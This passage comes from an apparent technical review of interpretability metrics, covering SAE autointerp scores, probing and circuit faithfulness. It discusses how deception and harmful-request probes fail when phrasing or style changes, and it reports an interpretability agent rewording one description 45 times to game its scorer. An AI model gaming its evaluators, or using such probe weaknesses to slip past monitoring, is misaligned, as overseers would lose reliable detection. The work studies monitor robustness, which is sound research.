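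### Latents from randomly initialised transformers

A latent can have an accurate description without reflecting anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input), and others had random embeddings too. As a control, they replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with fresh random noise, so the same token had a different input each time it appeared.

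On the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap was wider in small models, where latents from random networks scored noticeably lower. Heap and colleagues point out that an earlier study of one-layer transformers also found that autointerp scores separated trained from random models. Their result is therefore weaker than their title suggests, but the score failed to separate the two on larger models, which are closer to the ones people most want to understand.

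This may be because many of the latents from random models responded to a single word or word fragment, such as "papers", "tasks" or "Stark". A random network still treats the same word consistently, so an SAE can find a direction for it, and "the word 'papers'" is an accurate description of the resulting latent. Random weights can also preserve sparse features in superposition. If the input is f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives f₁(Ww₁) + f₂(Ww₂) + …, which changes the directions but leaves the features exactly as sparse. Real transformers also contain nonlinear steps, and Heap and colleagues leave open whether random networks only preserve sparse structure in language or add to it.

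Trained and random models did differ in how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, and some latents responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. In random models, the latents stayed close to single words. An average autointerp score hides this difference because a latent that detects one word can score as high as one that detects an abstract idea.

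Training the SAE evidently affects the score a good deal, even if training the model sometimes doesn't. When Paulo and colleagues tested an SAE with random weights on a trained model, its latents scored only 0.55 on fuzzing. The extent of the SAE's training may matter less, since Korznikov and colleagues got high scores from partly frozen SAEs. The score does fairly well in these tests as a measure of whether descriptions fit latents, but it is not a valid measure of whether the latents reflect learned computation, at least in larger models.

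### Does a higher score mean better steering?

Sharkey and colleagues count control over a model as part of understanding it, so one might hope that SAEs with better autointerp scores are also better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* with 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. The autointerp score was the share of a scorer's predictions that were correct. To measure steering, the researchers added a latent's direction to the model's activations while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for expressing the intended concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so it is zero if any grade is zero.

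They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which, ignoring ties, is

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) / all pairs

The τ was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419, so the SAE with the higher autointerp score was better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, where τ was 0.54 at an L0 of about 50. At an L0 of 520 or more, it was slightly negative but not significant.

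Many latents hardly affect the model's output, and Wang and colleagues suspected that these were obscuring the relationship. They amplified each latent, measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token, and kept the latents that caused large changes. Average steering scores roughly doubled, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, still low on a scale that goes up to 2. But τ fell to 0.082, with an interval from −0.056 to 0.224.

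Wang and colleagues conclude that for the most effective steering latents, interpretability is "at best irrelevant and potentially detrimental". The data don't support a claim that strong, because the interval still allows a modest positive relationship, and the autointerp score in this comparison describes each SAE as a whole, including latents that the selection discarded. Testing whether the best steering latents are less interpretable would require comparing the two scores latent by latent.

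There is also good reason to expect autointerp scores to be only weakly related to steering performance, because autointerp descriptions concern the texts that activate a latent, whereas steering depends on what the latent does to the output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that made the model write words about reputation but had no simple description in terms of its inputs, and its detection score was only 0.6. The autointerp score is therefore a poor way to choose an SAE for steering, even when it is a reasonable guide to what activates the latents.

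### Delphi, an agent and human experts

If the score measured how well someone understood a latent, experts with better tools should be able to raise it. Parkhamchuk and Payne tested this in a project for SPAR, a research mentoring programme. They first read Delphi's descriptions of 50 latents from an SAE on Gemma-2-2B and judged 19 inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven did not reflect that the latent was about the model's next word, two were factually wrong and three were hard to read.

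They then built an agent that could examine weak activations, write its own test texts, steer the model and revise its descriptions. They also asked interpretability researchers to describe latents using Neuronpedia, a website with similar tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the scoring. The average results for 27 latents, in percent, were:

| Method | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
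| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 |
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 |

The embedding test compares numerical summaries of the description and the excerpts, so no model has to apply the description as a rule.

Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts' descriptions were better and scored lower for that reason. The experts tried to cover weak activations, state exceptions and mention effects on the output. Delphi described one latent as "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5% on detection. The human description also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. This is strong evidence of a problem with the scorer, because anyone applying the longer description correctly would still accept every text containing "so far", and random texts seldom contain the other phrases. The longer description should therefore have scored nearly as well as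 Delphi's. The experts and Delphi scored about the same on the embedding test, which fits this reading, although that test agreed poorly with human ratings when Paulo and colleagues tried it.

It's also possible that the experts explained the latents worse. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged the human descriptions better by criteria they wrote themselves, and people can easily see patterns in a few examples that don't hold in general. Covering weak activations doesn't explain the experts' lower scores if the test samples those activations evenly, as it did for Paulo and colleagues, because describing them accurately should then raise the score.

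In an earlier study, Paulo and colleagues had people describe 100 latents. The human descriptions scored 0.75 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, almost the same as those from language models, and did best on simulation. So people can write descriptions that score well, and scorers don't always penalise human writing. The two studies' results may differ because of what Parkhamchuk and Payne asked their experts to include, though the SAEs and the scorer were different as well.

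Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that all three methods are near a ceiling because many latents have no clean description, but their results don't fit this explanation well. The experts scored far below the other two, and a simple script that tried several styles of description and kept the highest-scoring one beat both Delphi and the agent. Parkhamchuk and Payne say everything they tried drifted towards gaming the scorer. On one latent, the agent reworded its description 45 times in pursuit of a 2% gain, without investigating the latent any further.

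Several experiments could separate the two main readings. People could use each description, without knowing who wrote it, to predict activations on the same excerpts, with near misses among the negatives. If they did better with the experts' descriptions, the scorer would be at fault, and if they did better with Delphi's, the experts would be. A stronger scorer should narrow the gap only if the current one struggles to apply complicated descriptions. Researchers could also write texts for which two descriptions predict different activations, such as sentences containing "to date" but not "so far", and run the model on them to see whether the latent is active. Descriptions of a latent's effect on the output need a steering test, in which judges predict what amplifying the latent will do. Any of these tests should use many more than 27 latents, particularly since *Building Fast, Evaluating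 Slow* (van der Ben, Roch et al., 2026) found that choices such as which texts to sample affect autointerp scores more than the SAE's design does.

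## Probe accuracy as evidence of what a model represents

Autointerp starts from a latent, whereas probing starts from a concept. A linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and p is the estimated probability that the concept is present. Training adjusts only the direction w and the constant b, and leaves the model itself alone.

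Suppose a probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones with 99% accuracy. People use such results to support three different claims. The first, *presence*, is that the activations contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of request. The second, *representation*, is that the model represents harmfulness itself, and the probe tracks harmfulness rather than something correlated with it in the data. The third, *use*, is that the model's output depends on this information, for instance when it refuses a request.

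A probe's accuracy is direct evidence only that the representation contains the probed information, and only for inputs like those in the test. That is a weak claim, since the text of a request contains the information too. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation loses nothing about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. It therefore matters how simple a probe can be and still succeed.

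### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They then built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label and using that label wherever the word occurred, so that "run" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They defined

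selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network was slightly more accurate on the real task, but a probe that can memorise 92.8% of arbitrary labels might have largely memorised the real ones too. Cutting the hidden units to ten lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and about 12 points on the control task.

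Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe's results, in percent, were:

| Activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Judged by probe accuracy, layer 1 represents parts of speech best, and layer 2 barely improves on a network that has learned nothing from context. Hewitt and Liang suggest that these results could instead reflect word identity, which is a strong clue to part of speech and is easier to read from layer 1 and the untrained network than from layer 2. A probe on layer 2 would then have to get more of its accuracy from something else that the layer encodes.

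The same table shows a weakness of selectivity. All three rows used the same kind of probe, yet control accuracy varied by ten points, so it depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

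### Amnesic probing

Control tasks do not test whether the model uses the information a probe finds. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this by removing the information and observing the effect on the model's predictions. They trained a linear probe for a property, used a projection to remove the directions it relied on from the activations, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe was more than about a percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the resulting activations to the last part of BERT, a Google language model, to predict words. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

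Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. The results, in percent, were:

| Property | Commonest label | Probe accuracy | Words predicted after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Parts of speech (fine) | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Parts of speech (coarse) | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
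| Phrase starts | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Phrase ends | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The important result is that removing phrase boundaries did not harm BERT's performance, even though a probe finds them easily. Removing coarse parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because removing them took out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage.

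Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy was uncorrelated with a property's importance. This is less convincing, because they compared raw accuracies without accounting for how easy each property is to guess. Always guessing the most common label is right 86% of the time for named entities and 11% of the time for grammatical relations. Subtracting each property's baseline raises the rank correlation between probe accuracy and lost word predictions from roughly zero to about 0.77. Six properties are too few to rely on either figure, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that a model need not use what a probe can read.

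Even there, the finding applies only to one point in the model, since earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts and phrase ends lowered prediction accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, somewhat more than random removal did.

### What practice took from this work

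In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) reviewed these and other criticisms. He concluded that probes support relative claims about how easily a property can be extracted, but that absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to make. Showing that a model uses a property requires an intervention. The interventions he reviewed gave mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a language model's activations and made it better at matching verbs to their subjects, so probes sometimes find information that a model uses. But Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy found that models can encode a property even when it is useless for the task they were trained on.

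Control tasks are now a standard precaution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, presents them as the baseline for probe accuracy and adds that high selectivity shows the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That claim is too strong, because a control task detects memorisation, but a probe for harmfulness that detects the word "bomb" could have excellent selectivity, since the word does predict the label. Belinkov also notes that it is unclear how to build control tasks for properties of whole sentences, and harmfulness and deception are such properties.

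A control can rule out a particular confound if researchers know about it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main comparison beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. When nobody knows the confound in advance, researchers usually test the probe on data from a different source.

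### Harmful requests from unfamiliar datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven open models to separate one set of harmful requests from one set of ordinary ones. Accuracy on unseen examples from the same two sets was always above 98%. One probe on Gemma-3-4B, trained on harmful requests from BeaverTailsEval and ordinary ones from Alpaca, scored 99.6%. On other datasets, it correctly classified only 34.2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 29.5% of those in HarmBench, and 84.6% of the ordinary requests in Dolly.

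These figures may overstate the collapse. AdvBench and HarmBench contain only harmful requests, so 34.2% is the share of them that the probe flagged. A probe that still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, but had its threshold set too high, could produce the same number.

Wang and colleagues also found that the probes relied heavily on phrasing and trigger words instead. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A Gemma probe that recognised 99.0% of the original AdvBench requests correctly classified only 24.4% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o also rephrased them so that they no longer sounded like AdvBench, the figure rose to 82.7%. On harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process", the false alarm rate was 40 to 80%.

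The original test could not have revealed this, because a classifier that only counted words and short word sequences usually scored above 95% on it. The models themselves classified at least 96.5% of requests correctly when asked directly, and Wang and colleagues conclude that probes fail to use what models understand. That doesn't quite follow, since a model may compute whether a request is harmful only after being asked.

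Accuracy on the original test gave some indication of how well a probe would do on AdvBench. In each of three models, probes on the first layer scored 94 to 98% on the original test, while probes on later layers scored above 99% and recognised more AdvBench requests. But accuracy differed by at most 0.3 points between the middle and last layers, and in one of the three models the layer with the higher accuracy did worse on AdvBench.

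In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran a broader test with about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, leaving out one whole dataset at a time. Fomin measured AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, and it is 1 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for guessing.

| Model | AUC, familiar datasets | AUC, unfamiliar datasets |
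|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The probes lost a good deal of accuracy but stayed far above chance. On Llama, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7% on the safeguard dataset, but from 94.5% to 69.1% on jayavibhav. Scores on familiar data poorly predicted which models would lose the most accuracy.

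More varied training data seems to help. Fomin's Llama probe flagged 90.8% of AdvBench without having trained on it, while a probe that Wang and colleagues trained for the same model, using one harmful and one ordinary dataset, flagged 41.7%. The gap was smaller on HarmBench, at 42.8% and 29.0%. The two studies also differ in their classifiers and other details, so the training data may not account for all of the difference.

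Fomin could identify a prompt's dataset from Llama's raw activations with 89.1% accuracy. Eleven of the datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so recognising one of them reveals whether the prompt is harmful. This can't fully explain the gap, which was just as large on datasets that mix harmful and harmless prompts. Disabling 14 SAE latents that looked like dataset shortcuts also changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

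### Deception and truthfulness

Deception probes are often trained to tell whether a model was instructed to be honest or deceptive. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained one on Gemma 2 9B by giving the model the same factual statements after telling it to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. On ten datasets of the model's own answers, the probe's average AUC was 0.689. It scored 0.984 on Convincing Game, where the model is openly told to lie, but 0.374 on a part of the MASK benchmark, which puts models under pressure to contradict what they know. There, the probe usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones.

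Probes trained on examples from each test dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained information that separated honest from deceptive answers, but the general probe had learned a direction that often missed it. The probes trained on each dataset may have learned its quirks, as Fomin's results suggest they can, so their scores don't establish that the model represents deception.

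The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation among 2,000 probes, far more than the layer or the choice of facts. An instruction about lying under pressure raised the MASK score to 0.697. Choosing the best instruction for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but Natarajan and colleagues chose after seeing the test results. The best single instruction, chosen on separate examples, reached only 0.721. They think the probes detect an intent to deceive, and that different kinds of deception need different probes. If so, a probe might detect a narrow concept such as bluffing quite well and still be a poor guide to deception in general.

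A change in style alone can make a probe fail. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and they scored above 0.96 on clean benchmarks. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a paper on truth probes, reports that the change in style alone reduced Kumar's probes on the largest model to chance. But when the training data covered several styles, probes on the 4B and 27B models averaged about 0.98 on styles they had not seen. Kumar reasonably attributes the failure to narrow training data rather than to the method. However, this fix addresses changes in style, and the MASK result involves a different kind of lie.

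In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) transferred to the other two with an AUC of 1.000. The test was small, with 12 facts per subject and a model of 1.5 billion parameters. The honest and dishonest answers also followed the same templates in every subject, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probes may have learned the templates.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that the AUC of truthfulness probes fell steadily as the wording of statements moved away from the training data, in every model family tested. The AUC of the model's own stated probability that a statement was true fell about one and a half times as steeply as that of a linear probe, which suggests that some of the brittleness is in the models and not only in the probes.

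### Probes used only as detectors

Many people who build probes don't claim that the probes reveal anything about the model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) makes a practical argument for them. A model already computes its activations while answering, so a probe can check every conversation with almost no extra computation. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports probes about as good as classifiers built on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at a fraction of the cost. Using a probe and passing fewer than 10% of cases to a language model gave a lower miss rate than using the language model for every case. The company has deployed such probes against cyber misuse.

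For this purpose, accuracy is nearly the goal itself, and a probe that detects suspicious phrasing may be acceptable. In Fomin's test on unfamiliar datasets, a probe caught 53.1% of attacks hidden in documents and other outside data, while LlamaGuard, a safety classifier from Meta, caught 27.4% at a similar false-alarm rate. LlamaGuard was much better on plainly harmful requests, at 97.4% against the probe's 64.7%.

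In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) improved a probe without knowing what it measures. They appended a short instruction to each request, asking the model to classify the input, and took the activations at the end of the instruction. This raised AUC on unfamiliar datasets by up to about four points. On Llama-3.1-8B, the labels "malicious" and "benign" raised it by 3.8 points and the meaningless labels "A" and "B" by 3.6, although the meaningful labels did help when false alarms had to be very rare. David and Fomin explicitly do not claim that their probe measures harmfulness.

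The defence is sound but incomplete, because a detector also has to work on requests that nobody has collected yet. Its builders therefore need tests on unfamiliar data as much as anyone trying to understand the model does, even though they don't need to make claims about what the model represents or uses.

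## Faithfulness scores for circuits

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Researchers who study circuits try to avoid this problem by disabling parts of the model and observing how its output changes.

Researchers who study circuits treat the model as a graph. In a transformer, the nodes are usually attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. An edge runs from each component to every later component that can read its output. In the usual version of this graph, GPT-2 small (OpenAI, 2019) has 144 attention heads, 12 MLP layers and 32,491 edges.

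### Finding and testing a circuit

To find a circuit by hand, researchers work backwards from the output. They run the model on a prompt, replace one attention head's output with its output on a different prompt, and see how much the answer changes. They keep the heads with large effects and then look for earlier heads that influence those. Automated methods remove edges one at a time, estimate every edge's effect from gradients, or train a mask that switches off as many edges as possible while preserving the output.

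The standard test ablates everything outside the circuit and computes

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m measures performance on the task, M is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the "empty circuit", with every component ablated. Researchers often use the logit difference for m, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a particular wrong one. A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit does only as well as the empty circuit, and 1 means it does as well as the full model. Scores can fall outside this range. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another.

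A circuit's faithfulness score depends on the ablation method. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0. With one method, the empty circuit scores 0 and the circuit scores 3.5, so faithfulness is 3.5 / 4.0 = 0.875. With another, the empty circuit scores −1.0 and the same circuit scores 1.0, so faithfulness is (1.0 + 1.0) / (4.0 + 1.0) = 0.40. The second method might take the replacement values from a prompt where the wrong answer would be right, which pushes the output towards that answer. Averages over many prompts might not push the output towards either answer.

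Faithfulness also misses duplicated machinery. Suppose a model has two independent routes to the same answer, either of which is enough. A circuit containing one route is perfectly faithful but describes only half of what the model does. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, therefore added two criteria. Writing F for average performance, they call a circuit *complete* if

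|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

is small for every set K of the circuit's components. In other words, removing the same parts from the circuit and from the model should leave them performing about equally well. In the example, removing the one known route destroys the circuit but not the model, so the circuit is incomplete.

A circuit is *minimal* if every component v matters in at least some situation, meaning that there is a set K for which

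|F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. The test removes K first because each of two duplicate routes looks unnecessary while the other still works.

Checking every possible K takes too long, so later studies often ablate the whole circuit and apply the faithfulness formula to what is left. A perfect circuit scores 0 on this version of completeness, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) explains.

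### The indirect-object-identification circuit

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that introduce two people and then have one give something to the other. For example, "Mary and John were out shopping, and John gave a drink to" should be followed by "Mary". The model gives the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of such cases, with an average logit difference of 3.56. They found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that John's name appears twice, others steer attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. By itself, the circuit had a logit difference about 0.46 lower than the full model's, so it kept 87% of the model's performance. This older version of the score does not subtract the empty circuit's performance.

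When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over their function. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

They also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the "negative name movers", which lower the score of the right answer. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, so on faithfulness alone it beat the published circuit. But removing random sets of heads, or whole groups of them, easily showed that it was incomplete. The published circuit passed those tests but failed a harder one, in which an algorithm searched for the set of heads whose removal produced the largest gap between circuit and model. That gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

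Wang and colleagues got better evidence of understanding by testing a prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. When they inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. Still, the result shows that their account predicts behaviour on new inputs, which the 87% faithfulness score does not.

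### What changes when the ablation changes

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then retested Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit. The original test ablated whole heads, using average values from prompts with three unrelated names, and distinguished between positions in the sentence. Using values from a single such prompt or ignoring positions generally lowered the score, while ablating edges instead of heads raised it. The edge-level test that distinguished positions came closest to what the circuit was supposed to show, but its median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit outperformed the full model.

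The faithfulness score also depended on the order of averaging. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences, then took the percentage. Taking a percentage for each prompt and averaging those gave a substantially higher score. Scores for single prompts also varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, which supports the warning by Sharkey and colleagues about relying on averages.

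Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation changes the task a circuit is tested on. Replacing activations outside the circuit with their averages over similar prompts preserves whatever those prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next. Setting those activations to zero removes this shared information, so the circuit must also compute that the next token should be a name.

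Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program that calculates the proportion of preceding letters that are x's. One edge carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Replacing its value with one from another input therefore changes nothing, which excludes the edge from the circuit, but replacing it with zero destroys the position information, which includes it. An earlier study had scored three discovery algorithms against the circuit for zero ablation, even though the algorithms used values from other inputs, and all three appeared to miss part of it. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the circuit for the ablation they used, and made all three work on edges, all three recovered it perfectly.

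A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on what counts as keeping an edge. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) compared tests that keep only the selected edges with tests that keep every edge leaving a selected component. The second kind, which is common, tests a much larger circuit than the one the researcher reports, and it inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

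Some recent work explains its faithfulness scores more carefully. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) counts a circuit as faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the difference between the normal and ablated runs, and reports values above 100% as overshoot. It also calls some of its results "reconstruction circuits", because they depend on the particular pair of runs and may not show how the behaviour normally arises.

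### Statistical tests and an illusion

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) replaced a single score with three pass-or-fail tests. *Equivalence* requires the circuit and the full model to be about equally likely to outperform each other on a random example. *Independence* requires the performance of what remains after the circuit is removed to be statistically unrelated to the full model's. *Minimality* compares each edge in the circuit with randomly added edges that presumably do nothing.

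Two circuits compiled from programs passed all three tests. Of four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained transformers, one for continuing repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The indirect-object circuit and one for comparing years failed all three.

These tests are so strict that a circuit that always scored 1% below the model would fail equivalence, and a circuit with one unnecessary edge would fail minimality. On an easier test, the indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits with up to 90% as many edges as the whole model. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its edges with little loss of faithfulness. So the circuit that scored 87% is an unusual part of the model, though it is not clear exactly which edges belong in it.

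*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that replacing the value along one direction in a component's activations can change the output as if a feature had changed, even when the model doesn't use that direction to represent the feature.

An example with two activations shows how this can happen. Suppose the first is 1 or −1, depending on the feature, but no later layer uses it. The second affects the output but is always 0. Replacing the component of (1, 0) along the diagonal, the direction that weights both activations equally, with that of (−1, 0) gives (0, −1). The second activation has changed, so the output changes too, and the diagonal looks like the feature's direction. But swapping either activation alone would not have changed the output. The intervention has activated what Makelov and colleagues call a "dormant parallel pathway".

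They concluded that a successful intervention on a direction needs further evidence, not that researchers should stop using the method. Researchers have continued to use it, including in a 2025 benchmark that scores such interventions on prompts hidden from participants. Hidden prompts help against overfitting, but they would not expose this illusion, because the swap in the example works on every prompt.

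### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark and planted circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues introduced that benchmark in *MIB* (2025). For circuits, they fixed the pairs of prompts used for ablation so that scores would be comparable across methods. They chose two familiar tasks and two that circuit researchers had hardly studied, because concentrating on the same tasks encourages researchers to tune their methods to them. Familiar tasks are also a poor test of AI agents, which may already know the circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows that GPT-5 can describe the indirect-object circuit when asked.

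Mueller and colleagues measured faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, instead of judging a single circuit. One score is the average distance between faithfulness and 1 across all sizes, so lower is better. Another is the average faithfulness itself, which increases when circuits do better than the model. They separated the two because people had been using "faithfulness" both for matching the model and for performing the task well.

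To test whether methods find the right edges, researchers need a model whose circuit they already know. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 85 small transformers trained to implement the circuits of compiled programs, plus one trained on a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. Because their weights come from training, these models should resemble ordinary models more than directly compiled ones do. Mueller and colleagues trained a similar indirect-object model and used AUC to measure how well each method distinguished the planted circuit's edges from the rest. Guessing should again give an AUC of about 0.5.

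| Method | Distance, GPT-2 | Distance, Qwen-2.5 | Finding the planted circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact effect of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Gradient estimate for edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Gradient estimate, several steps | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Gradient estimate for whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Similarity of outputs and inputs | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
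| Trained mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

The method with the best faithfulness on GPT-2 was the worst at finding the planted circuit. But this comparison is between two different models, and Mueller and colleagues ran the exact method on fewer examples because it is slow. On Qwen the two measures agree better. The methods with low distances all found the planted circuit fairly well, and the only method that found it despite a high distance was the similarity-based one, which doesn't use interventions. Faithfulness scores thus seem useful for identifying a group of good methods but not for ranking the methods within it.

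A method can also get a better faithfulness score by matching the test conditions, without ranking the edges better. When the gradient method used average values instead of values from the benchmark's fixed prompts, its distance on GPT-2 worsened from 0.03 to 0.29, but its score for finding the planted circuit improved from 0.73 to 0.78.

A method can have a low distance and still do badly on small circuits, because the average weights every size equally, so half of the weight goes to circuits with more than half of the model's edges. A method could recover nothing with up to 2% of the edges, recover everything from 5% upwards, and still have a distance of about 0.03. This is a serious weakness because people usually want small circuits. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) addresses it by giving small circuits more weight.

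A 2025 shared task invited researchers to improve on the benchmark's results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked well, as did discarding components whose effects were unstable.

### Several circuits for one task

Planted circuits provide one right answer by construction, but an ordinary model may not have a single right answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested this on a network small enough to check exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many of its subnetworks computed XOR perfectly, each had several valid interpretations, and the usual causal tests gave no basis for choosing between them.

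*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found two largely different circuits in GPT-2 that could each do the indirect-object task with all other edges set to zero. The search for the second circuit penalized reusing edges from the first. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 edges, about twice as many as chance would predict. In twenty searches without the penalty, each from a different random start, only 20 edges appeared in every circuit.

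Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a common core, but their other results make that conclusion less clear. Twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common, so even 20 shared edges need explaining. A set of 11 edges common to many circuits also chose the right name over 90% of the time by itself, and three of those edges alone did so 86.7% of the time. Removing those three from circuits already found cut average accuracy to 52.3%, close to guessing, and a new search that excluded them found no circuit above 80% accuracy. Chen and colleagues reply that the search found accurate circuits without the three edges when they treated the two possible name orders as separate tasks.

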